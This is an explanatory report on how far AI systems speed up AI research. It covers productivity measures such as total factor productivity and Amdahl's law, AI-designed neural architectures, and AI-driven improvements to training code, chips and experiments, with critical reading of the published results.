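# How much AI speeds up AI research, and what it adds to total factor productivity

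## How AI models are developed and what total factor productivity measures

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of artificial intelligence systems, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on a workshop it hosted in July 2025. For most of the field's history people drove every step of this work, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. Researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), but the scale is new. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that entered its codebase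 as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research can differ widely without contradicting one another, because they measure different things. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median answer was that AI had raised their own output about fourfold. Yet Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, noted that in April the company described the effect on the overall pace of its AI progress as well short of a doubling. To judge whether a technology has made a company or a country more productive, economists usually look at another measure, total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined.

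### From raw text to a finished model

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units and the connections between them. Developers train the network on examples instead of writing its behaviour by hand. They feed it a very large number of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the output is wrong (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The network's architecture is the set of operations it performs, their order and how they connect. Most leading models use the transformer, an architecture whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most at each point.

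Developers rarely publish the data and decisions behind their models. K2-Horizon, a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception. Its developers released the training data, code and logs along with the weights. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the full sequence of development steps for the largest model, which has about 375 billion weights.

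The team first gathered web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, then added about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text, which other models write or rewrite. The proportions matter, so the team chose its mix by predicting how a full-size model would score on benchmarks. This led it to include a lot of web text.

A better architecture can also deliver the same ability with less compute, the processing power used to train models, run experiments and run AI agents. The largest K2-Horizon model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only about 23 billion of its weights for any one token. A smaller K2-Horizon model combines this sparse layout with two new components. It nearly matches a conventional model that the team trained on the same data, while using one-seventh as many active weights. Researchers often measure such savings and extra chips on a single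 scale, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms.

Pretraining uses most of the compute. The network starts from scratch and learns to predict the next token, in this case on 15.1 trillion tokens, which gives it most of its knowledge and its general command of language. Mistakes at this scale are expensive, so the team settled the main choices beforehand with small experiments. A shorter stage, mid-training, continues next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material and increases the amount of text the model can handle at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

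The next stage is post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The model acts in an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated customer, a verifier scores the outcome, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The K2 team used this method to train five separate experts in fields such as search and scientific reasoning, then merged them into one model in a few minutes. Evaluations of the merged model revealed gaps, including unfamiliar formats for agent software, which the team closed with a final round of training on demonstrations. All of post-training took 13.3 days of machine time.

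Developers evaluate the model at every stage and use the results to adjust the data and the next round of training. The published timeline leaves out data preparation, small test experiments and time spent waiting for machines. A lot of the human work happens during these steps.

### The work people do, and what it uses up

A list of training stages is therefore a poor guide to what researchers spend their days on. The research group Epoch AI considered sorting the work by stage and decided against it, partly because a task such as writing code for experiments would turn up under every heading. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database of about 1,000 US occupations and their tasks, follows the research cycle instead. It has six categories, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) glosses roughly as follows:

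1. Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build: code and datasets.
4. Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the service to users.
5. Analyse: experiments, models, their deployment and other people's work.
6. Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Work on the K2-Horizon project included deciding (choosing a web-heavy mix), building (writing the pipelines for synthetic text) and analysing (finding where the merged model still failed).

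Epoch AI breaks the six categories into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are quite subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but the task list is still useful for checking which parts of the job a benchmark covers when scores on it jump. Anthropic uses a coarser division between engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). Anthropic reports that in both, Claude is far better at carrying out well-specified work than at choosing goals.

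The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data, specialised labour and computing resources (compute) as the inputs to AI development, and puts the total cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers increasingly use labour and compute to produce data, such as the synthetic text in K2-Horizon, so the list can largely be reduced to those two inputs. Researchers need compute for the final training run, for the many smaller experiments that precede it and, increasingly, for the coding agents that assist them, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input.

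The effects of coding agents and compute are hard to separate in practice. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and that the rise coincided with heavier use of its coding agent. Its supply of compute had also grown a great deal since 2025. More chips would have allowed more experiments even without agents, so the record alone doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

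### Labour productivity and the residual

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour of work. It is easy to understand and fairly easy to measure, but it can rise for several reasons. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) separates three: workers become more skilled or experienced, they get more or better equipment (capital deepening), or the same inputs yield more output than before. The third is total factor productivity (TFP) growth, which is measured as the growth that remains after accounting for the first two.

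The usual starting point is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A · Kᵃ · L¹⁻ᵃ

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is hours of labour and A is TFP. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, gives the weight of capital. Under standard assumptions about competitive markets it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, so statisticians can read it from national accounts or a company's books. Nobody can observe A directly. For small changes, though, the formula turns into a simple sum of growth rates, and rearranging it isolates A:

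growth of A = growth of Y − a × growth of K − (1 − a) × growth of L

Suppose output grows by 5%, capital by 6% and hours of labour by 1%, and the weight on capital, a, is 0.35. Capital then contributes 0.35 × 6 = 2.1 percentage points of output growth, and labour contributes 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 points. The remaining 2.25 points are TFP growth. Labour productivity rises by about 4% (5% minus 1%), of which 2.25 points come from TFP and 1.75 from capital deepening.

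Suppose instead that capital grows by 12% because companies are buying chips and data centres, and everything else stays the same. Labour productivity still rises by 4%, but TFP growth falls to 0.15%. A boom in AI investment can therefore raise output per hour substantially while TFP barely grows.

Official statistics treat AI in a similar way. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics says in *Productivity and Super Intelligence* ("super intelligence" is the agency's new name for AI) that it captures AI use implicitly, through its measure of software capital. To that extent AI counts as an input, and TFP rises only if output grows by more than the inputs can explain. The same page describes TFP as the combined effect of what statisticians cannot yet measure, including technological change, economies of scale and shifts of resources between uses. Economists commonly treat TFP as the best available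 proxy for technological progress, but it is what remains after subtracting the contribution of inputs from output growth, so it also includes errors in measuring output or inputs such as capital.

### Seven measures that people confuse

Several other quantities lie between the time one programmer saves and a country's TFP, and public discussion often confuses one with another.

| Measure | What it counts |
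|---|---|
| Task speed-up | The time a given task takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. |
| Amount of activity | How much people and agents produce or do, in lines of code, experiments or hours of agent running time. |
| Researcher uplift | The factor by which AI multiplies the useful output of a researcher's working time. |
| Total factor speed-up | The factor by which AI assistance raises the overall pace of AI research, when compute counts as an input alongside labour. |
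| Pace of capability gains | How fast the abilities of successive models rise, whatever the cause. |
| Company TFP | What a company produces per unit of all its measured inputs. |
| Economy TFP | What a whole economy produces per unit of all its measured inputs. |

Activity is the easiest of these to record but the hardest to interpret. Anthropic says its eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. One reason is that people take on more work when AI makes it easier. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them easy "Cadillac tasks". Such a task may show an enormous speed-up but add very little value. People seem to notice the difference in their own work. In a separate survey of AI use by METR (2026), participants reported a median threefold change in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold change in the value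 of what they did.

Researcher uplift is meant to measure AI's value to research. Kwa defines an uplift of X as a benefit equal to having every researcher work X times faster at everything. He distinguishes this from a "parallel" version, in which AI is as useful as having X times as many researchers. The two can differ because ten people cannot always do in one week what one person does in ten weeks.

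The pace of capability gains also depends on factors unrelated to AI assistance with research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looks for a faster trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. If a company trained its next model on far more chips, that score could climb faster even if its researchers had no help from AI.

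Total factor speed-up and TFP are especially easy to confuse because their names are so similar. Total factor speed-up concerns progress in AI research, while TFP concerns the value of goods and services. The two can temporarily move in opposite directions. Sytsma points out that when a company spends $100 million on developing its own AI model and reorganising around it, accountants treat much of the sum as an operating cost rather than an investment. An AI laboratory could therefore look less productive in its accounts when its research is going fastest.

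### Why a gain shrinks on the way up

Suppose half of a job becomes ten times faster and the other half stays as it was. A job of 10 hours then takes 5 hours for the untouched half and half an hour for the rest. The total is 5.5 hours, so the whole job has become about 1.8 times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the original time that speeds up, and s the factor by which it does so, then

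overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Speeding up the fast half further adds almost nothing to the overall speedup. If that half becomes a hundred times faster instead of ten, the overall speedup rises from 1.82 to 1.98, and it can never reach 2. Anthropic says it has already run into a case of this, in which its staff and their agents produced more code and human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

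Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they usually don't. METR gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four hours on four one-hour code changes, until AI halves the time each change takes. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. But the engineer can use the two spare hours to make four more code changes. This new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so by that measure the gain is 50%. For someone who divides their time sensibly, the true gain in value lies between these two figures. Where it falls depends on how well extra code makes up for documents left unwritten.

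Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. At zero, the scarcer input limits output and Amdahl's law holds exactly, so a tenfold speed-up on half the job gives the researcher an overall gain of about 1.8. At one, the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula Kwa uses gives a gain of √10, or about 3.2. The elasticity is difficult to measure.

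The pace of a research project also depends on compute. Suppose a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run, and AI does nothing to shorten the wait. If AI makes the researchers work 1.8 times faster, the project will move only about 1.3 times faster. A real laboratory would gain more than this, because researchers start other work while they wait and may use the time to design experiments that need fewer chips. Compute still limits progress, however. OpenAI calls it a gating factor and expects that it may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

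When some firms raise their total factor productivity (TFP), the effect on the whole economy's TFP depends mostly on how much of its output they produce. If firms that produce a tenth of the economy's output raise their TFP by 10% and other firms change nothing, the economy's TFP rises by about 1%. According to Sytsma, the economy-wide gain can grow if other firms adopt the improvement or if labour and capital move to the firms that already have it.

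## Architectures proposed by AI systems

A better architecture cuts the cost of every training run that uses it, so researchers have long tried to automate the search for one. Saying that an AI system "designed" an architecture can mean four things. A program may have searched a set of options that people defined in advance. A language model may have proposed an architecture outside any such set and written the code for it. An automated system may have trained many candidates and selected the best by experiment. Or a developer may have built a released model on a design that came from an AI system. Only this last case affects the models people use, and it is the hardest to establish.

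### Searching a space that people defined

Modern neural architecture search goes back to Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The method trains one network, the controller, to write strings of symbols that describe the layouts of other networks. The system then builds and trains those networks, and reinforcement learning adjusts the controller according to how well they perform. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, this produced a network that performed better than most human designs of the time. But the controller could only combine operations that people had chosen in advance.

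Searches of this kind still work. *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) tested layouts in small models and scaled up the best. At sizes from 350 million to 8 billion weights, the resulting models predicted unseen text better than Llama 3.2, a conventional transformer that Meta released in 2024. Their average accuracy on benchmarks was up to about 2% higher. Composer does not use language-model agents, so it is a useful baseline for judging what agents add.

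*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) notes that a language model can write architecture code directly, which makes the range of possible designs practically unlimited. In the paper's system, a language model proposes and tests architectures until it stops making progress, then defines a bounded space for a conventional algorithm to search.

### From a written proposal to a trained model

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and Dartmouth College that imitates the working routine of a research group. Genesys starts with five architectures designed by people, including the GPT transformer and Mamba2, which carries a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. It stores these and every later design in a family tree, along with their code and test results.

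To propose a new design, an agent picks one or two designs from the tree, consults a library of 297 papers and writes up a modification. Three times out of four, the proposal changes one component of an existing design. Otherwise it usually combines parts of two designs, and one time in twenty the agent starts from scratch. A second agent reviews the proposal as a critical peer reviewer would, checks that it is new by comparing it with earlier proposals, and scores it. The two agents repeat this until the score passes a threshold.

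Other agents then turn the proposal into code, one component at a time. A planner chooses the next component and a coder writes it. An automatic checker runs the code to confirm, for instance, that the network can learn from its errors and cannot see the tokens it is supposed to predict. Another agent rates the code's quality and how closely it follows the proposal. If a component fails, the agents rewrite only that component. In a test on 100 proposals, the agents produced valid code for 92%. The share fell to 73% when they wrote the whole design at once, and to 30% without the automatic checker.

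Training takes the most compute, so Genesys uses a "ladder of scales". It first trains about 1,000 models of 14 million parameters on 0.7 billion tokens each. It then trains promising designs at larger sizes, keeping fewer at each step, until only five reach 350 million parameters and 50 billion tokens. Cheng and colleagues reported 1,162 new designs at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, 1,062 of which were pretrained. The test results guided the search. Over the first 300 designs, average benchmark accuracy rose by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a version of the system that could not use the test results.

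Genesys's best-known result is that its best designs outperformed known architectures on 6 of 9 common benchmarks. The comparison set five designs from Genesys against five human ones at 350 million parameters, and the six wins were spread across all five Genesys designs. Even if all ten models were equally good, the Genesys group would come first on six or more of nine independent benchmarks about a quarter of the time. Geogate, a transformer variant, had the highest average of the Genesys designs at 61.81%. The ordinary GPT transformer averaged 61.78%, and the other four Genesys designs averaged less than that. Genesys therefore matched good human designs at this size without clearly improving on them.

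### Rearranging known parts and writing new ones

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two related systems from May 2026. AIRA-Compose arranges basic building blocks, and AIRA-Design writes new mechanisms.

AIRA-Compose gave 11 agents a budget of 24 hours. The agents tested candidate architectures with only millions of parameters, and the researchers scaled up the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. This produced 14 architectures in two families: "AIRAformers", which are built on the transformer, and "AIRAhybrids", which mix transformer and Mamba components. In pretraining at 1 billion parameters, they consistently outperformed Llama 3.2 and the architectures that Composer had found without agents. The best in each family, AIRAformer-D and AIRAhybrid-D, improved accuracy over Llama 3.2 by 2.4% and 3.8% respectively. Composer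 had already gained about 2% over the same model, so the agents' own contribution is probably smaller than these gains.

Pepe and colleagues also report that another design, AIRAformer-C, "scales" 54% faster than Llama 3.2. This has nothing to do with how soon a training run finishes. It concerns how quickly a model improves as its developers spend more compute. Loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, usually falls along a curve of this form:

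loss = floor + k · C^(−α)

C is compute, k is a constant and the floor is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The exponent α sets the steepness of the curve, so "54% faster" most naturally means that α is 54% higher. If α is 0.05 for the older design, ten times more compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. With an α of 0.077, it removes about 16%.

The advantage of a steeper scaling curve grows with each tenfold increase in compute, so it would be most valuable at frontier size. But the estimate comes from much smaller models, which makes the advantage least certain at that size. A design with a steeper curve can also perform worse at low compute, and the design with the 54% figure is not the one with the 2.4% accuracy gain.

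AIRA-Design tested invention more directly by having 20 agents write new attention mechanisms for tasks in which distant parts of a long input depend on each other. The best came within 2.3% of the human record on matching documents and within 2.6% on classifying text. (The agents also wrote training scripts, one of which, by an agent using Claude Opus 4.5, beat the best published score on the Autoresearch benchmark, but that is an improvement to training code.) So the agents surpassed their human-made baselines when rearranging known parts and came close to the human record when writing new mechanisms.

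### Picking winners from 1,773 candidates

Standard attention requires a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. Linear attention avoids this with a fixed-size memory that the model updates as it reads. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes designs as differing mainly in what the memory holds, how the model revises it and how it retrieves information. These choices can be combined in many ways, which suits an automated system that can run many experiments.

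*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, ASI-Arch, built to improve on a linear design called DeltaNet. A "researcher" agent reads the results of earlier experiments and notes on about 100 papers, then proposes a design and writes the code. An "engineer" agent trains the model and has a debugging agent repair the code if it crashes. An "analyzer" agent records the lessons from each experiment for use in the next round. The system chooses which designs to build on using a score with three equal parts: the improvement in loss, the improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

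The search ran 1,773 experiments on models of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 candidates beat DeltaNet. The team retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. It then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The best of these beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat it by 0.34. Rules the system drew from its winning designs also improved three other linear architectures, by between 0.14 and 2.05 points, so its findings don't seem specific to DeltaNet.

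The paper's first version drew a lot of scepticism, partly because of its title, "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", and its talk of superintelligence. The present version has dropped both. The forum LessWrong rejected a post called *asi arch does this hold up* under its rules on AI-written text, but the post makes two more specific objections that are easy to check against the paper. The first is that a third of the score comes from a language model, which may favour a persuasive description over a good design. The second is that the "scaling law for scientific discovery" was a straight line through the results of one search. Xu and colleagues have since repeated a shorter version of the search twice with similar results, though this doesn't show that the line would continue. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives the same figures of 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it is not independent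 confirmation.

The rating by a language model matters less for the five finalists, since their published scores come from ordinary benchmarks. But the five gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search and only 0.29 on six new ones. Such a drop would be expected if part of the larger gain was luck, since the finalists were picked from many candidates. They also train 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and need 42% to 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so DeltaNet could have learned from more text in the same time. For a laboratory that is short of compute, the real gain is smaller than the published one and may be zero.

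The winning designs were not very original either. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where each design idea came from. It attributed 48.6% of the ideas in the 105 winning designs to the human literature, 44.8% to the system's own experiments and 6.6% to original invention. The most successful designs mostly combined familiar components, such as gates and convolutions, in new ways, as much human research on architectures also does.

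### Changing a network while it trains

In all of these systems the architecture is fixed before training starts. In *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (November 2026), from the company doubleAI, an agent can change it during training. The agent inspects the network's internal state to find what the network is failing to learn. It can then change the data, the training objective, the rule for updating the weights or the architecture itself. Its most unusual tool is the "code layer", a small program that the agent writes and inserts into the network. Ordinary training continues around the new layer and adjusts how much the network relies on it.

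One experiment used CLRS-Text, a collection of problems that call for classical algorithms. A transformer trained on problems of certain sizes could solve those sizes but did poorly on the sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. The improvement is large, but the task favours the method because a classical algorithm is an exact rule that a program can apply to inputs of any size. Most of what a language model learns is not an exact rule, and doubleAI itself notes that code cannot capture the countless statistical patterns in large datasets.

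In another experiment, the agent was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with downloadable weights, working on itself. It wrote a code layer that reads its own hidden states, and its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%. Each competition has only a few dozen problems, so the gain is a handful of correct answers, but this is still a direct example of a model improving its performance by modifying its own architecture. doubleAI calls its results early signs, and none of them shows that an agent could safely intervene in a frontier training run, where a mistake can waste weeks of compute.

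### From small tests to frontier size

The case for automated design depends on whether improvements in small models carry over to large ones. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took about 18,000 times as much compute as each of ASI-Arch's final tests and about 20,000 times as much as each of Genesys's. These estimates assume that training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of tokens.

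Architecture changes proposed by humans have a poor record even over much smaller increases in scale. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) retested 19 published changes to the transformer (the paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline). Every model had 1.2 billion parameters and the same data and training recipe. Only two changes produced improvements that remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. One of those two failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

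Zhao and colleagues also trained the same model three times from different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance. At 1.2 billion parameters, they treat any gain below about half a point as noise. This threshold does not transfer exactly to other studies, because noise depends on the benchmarks. If it were applied to ASI-Arch, two of the five finalists' leads over DeltaNet (0.44 and 0.07 points) would count as noise, as would Mamba2's lead of 0.34. The comparison "three times the gain of Mamba2" would then mean little, because Mamba2's gain may be due to chance.

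All seven promising changes that the team retested at 3 billion parameters still helped, and the two clear failures that trained successfully at that size still didn't. But the ranking of the seven changed a lot, and the best one at 1.2 billion parameters dropped to sixth. So a small test can suggest whether a design helps, but it's a poor guide to which of several good designs is best.

Small tests can also miss real improvements. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters to study "Canon layers", a human invention that passes information directly between neighbouring tokens. In earlier tests with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, most differences between architectures had disappeared, and the benefit of Canon layers was generally not visible, but it became visible with at least 1 trillion tokens. At 8 billion parameters,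 a transformer with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to match the final score of an ordinary one on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This is equivalent to 1.4 times the effective compute, not counting a 2% to 3% slowdown in each training step.

An automated search that selected designs by their benchmark scores at the smaller scale could easily have discarded Canon layers. The problem may be worse for the most valuable ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that, in small models, a handful of past innovations account for most of the measured gains. It raises the possibility that the largest historical gains came from innovations that help more as compute grows, which small-scale tests would undervalue.

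Standard benchmarks can also miss poor recall in linear models, the kind ASI-Arch works on. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, linear models matched or beat transformers on the usual tests of knowledge and common sense, yet could not reliably recall a birth year from a passage with only 500 unrelated tokens. ASI-Arch selects models largely with benchmarks of this kind, so the models it selects could have the same weakness without the benchmarks revealing it.

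Researchers can make small experiments more informative. Allen-Zhu discovered the value of Canon layers by testing models of under 100 million parameters on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, and the large runs largely confirmed the predictions. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue that small experiments mislead mainly because researchers poorly tune settings such as the learning rate, to which small models are very sensitive. The team saw no regular relation between model size and loss when it tried 4 combinations of settings per size, but with 256 it found an accurate one, starting from models of just 4 million parameters. Using this method, it correctly determined where a transformer's normalisation layers should go, a question that had taken the field years to settle. However, they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate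 exact losses to larger models, which is a reason for caution about figures such as AIRAformer-C's 54%.

ASI-Arch ran only one experiment for each of its 1,773 designs, so it could not tune the settings for each one. Some designs may have won because they suited the standard settings, and some good designs may have lost because they needed different ones. Tuning a shortlist more thoroughly at 20 million parameters would be affordable, but confirming the results at large scale would be much harder to afford. Allen-Zhu puts a single training run with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens at about 40,000 GPU-hours, or $100,000. Testing one design properly at that size would therefore take about twice the 20,000 or so GPU-hours that ASI-Arch used to generate and screen all 1,773.

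Agents can easily generate candidate architectures, but finding out which ones work at scale still takes a lot of compute, which limits how much automated design can speed up AI research. *ArchSpace* (2026) offers a shared testing procedure that could reduce duplicated effort. The procedure compares each design with a baseline at five compute budgets, then trains 1-billion-parameter models on 160 billion tokens. Even this final stage uses only about 1/2,000 of the compute used to pretrain K2-Horizon.

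### Adoption in released models

Genesys, AIRA and ASI-Arch produced research models, and none of the three projects claims that a developer has used one of its designs in a released model. doubleAI modified a released DeepSeek model, but this was an outside experiment and does not show that DeepSeek has adopted the change.

To show that an AI-proposed architecture has been adopted, a developer would have to identify a component in a released model and trace the idea for it to an AI system. Open models make it possible to identify the component. For example, Allen-Zhu notes that two recent open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), contain short convolutions, the type of operation that Canon layers use. But we can't tell from this where their developers got the idea, because short convolutions were in use before Canon layers, and in any case people invented both.

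Outsiders usually cannot see the components of closed models. Figures on AI-written code do not show whether an AI system chose the architecture, because an agent can write all the code for one that a person chose.

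## AI improvements to training code, chips and experiments

AI systems also improve the training code, chips and experiments behind models whose architecture people chose. These changes are usually smaller than a new architecture, but companies have put several of them into production and published the gains. Most of these systems repeatedly change some code, run it, measure the result with an automatic test, and keep the change if the result is better. The automated architecture searches worked the same way, with benchmark scores as the main test.

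### A fixed goal and an automatic score

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that imitates natural selection. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores each attempt. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. In each round, it shows some of the better ones to a language model, which writes altered versions. The evaluator runs and scores these versions, and the scores determine which programs go into later prompts. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system uses a fast Gemini model for a wide range of ideas and a stronger one for more considered suggestions.

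This arrangement suits language models because it limits the harm from their mistakes. If 99 out of 100 suggested changes are useless, the evaluator discards them without anyone having to read them, and the program still ends up faster. The loop can also run overnight and on many machines at once.

But the score has to capture what the user wants, and setting it up can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

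Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a simple version of the loop, in March 2026. A coding agent edits the training code of a small language model, runs a short training session and keeps the edit if the score improves. METR lists the speed-ups that autoresearch found in nanochat, Karpathy's compact code for training a chat model, as anecdotal evidence that agents can contribute to AI research on their own. Nanochat is tiny by frontier standards, so the gains might not carry over to large training runs.

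### From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in one of the kernels used to train Gemini, a frontier model. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Google DeepMind reports that the change made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Amdahl's law explains the difference. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time (1 − 1/1.23). If that saving shortened the whole training run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the run (0.19 × 5% ≈ 1%). Even cutting the kernel's time to zero would have shortened training by only about 5%. If AlphaEvolve sped up every part of the run by the same factor, training would take about 19% less time.

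AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025, Google had used it for more than a year, and the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

Both gains raise efficiency once, without making it grow faster afterwards. It takes about 70 successive gains of 1% to double efficiency. METR cites two analyses of the computation needed to train a model at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. In both, efficiency rose about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. At that pace, a 1% improvement equals about a week of ordinary progress. To speed up AI research noticeably, AI systems would have to find many such improvements every year, beyond those that people would have found anyway.

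The time AlphaEvolve saves engineers may therefore matter more than its improvement to any single kernel. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Engineers could use that time to optimise kernels that were previously not worth the effort.

### Chip design

Chip design suits the same loop, because software can check that a circuit still gives the right answers and estimate its size, speed and power use. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that Google had already heavily optimised. Google adopted the change in a later version of its AI chip, the TPU.

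OpenAI published results of this kind in November 2026 in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which covers Jalapeño, the company's first chip of its own, and processors from AMD. A Chinese news report on the post, 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), gives the main figures. OpenAI began using GPT-4o on Jalapeño's design in early 2025. One change to a multiplier reduced its logic area by about 15% and let it finish in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes together reduced the logic area of the chip's vector units by about 13% and of its matrix units by about 10%. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

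In the work with AMD, OpenAI's models rewrote the code that describes important parts of AMD's leading graphics processor. The designs improved by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. AMD has included some of the changes in a chip design it recently sent for manufacture. OpenAI says the project made about a year's normal design progress in less than five months, which would make this part of the work at least 2.4 times faster. That figure depends on OpenAI's estimate of how long the work would normally take.

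The 13% and 10% figures apply to logic in the computing units. A chip also needs memory and connections, so a smaller circuit does not improve the whole chip by the same percentage. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, at peak throughput, the Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems it was compared with. Most of the design choices behind that result, such as keeping data close to where the chip uses it, involve much more than the AI-optimised circuits.

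AI-written code for Jalapeño ran selected blocks of one language model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. OpenAI points out that these figures do not apply to the full model.

Hardware gains also take a long time to reach researchers. GPT-4o was already being used to work on the Jalapeño chip in early 2025, but in August 2026 OpenAI was still planning to start deploying the chip by the end of the year. Jalapeño is an inference chip, meaning it runs trained models, so it won't directly shorten pretraining. It can still help research by making coding agents cheaper to run.

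### Anthropic's tests on training code and experiments

Anthropic runs the same optimisation test each time it releases a model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

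The test is good evidence that Claude has improved, because the task stayed the same. But Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up, since the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The company also gives no figure for what a person could achieve in a week or a month. Frontier laboratories have optimised their training code for years, so an agent could speed it up by far less than 52-fold. AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up of a single Gemini kernel is probably more realistic.

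Anthropic also gave agents a research problem in which they had to design the experiments themselves. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers measure success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

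The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. At $150 an hour, two people working 40 hours each would cost $12,000, so the agents' better result was not simply due to a vastly larger budget.

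However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and small-scale architecture searches have the same limitation. People also chose the research problem and wrote the scoring rules. The experiment shows that agents can plan and run a long series of experiments towards a fixed target, but the 97% does not measure progress on supervising frontier models.

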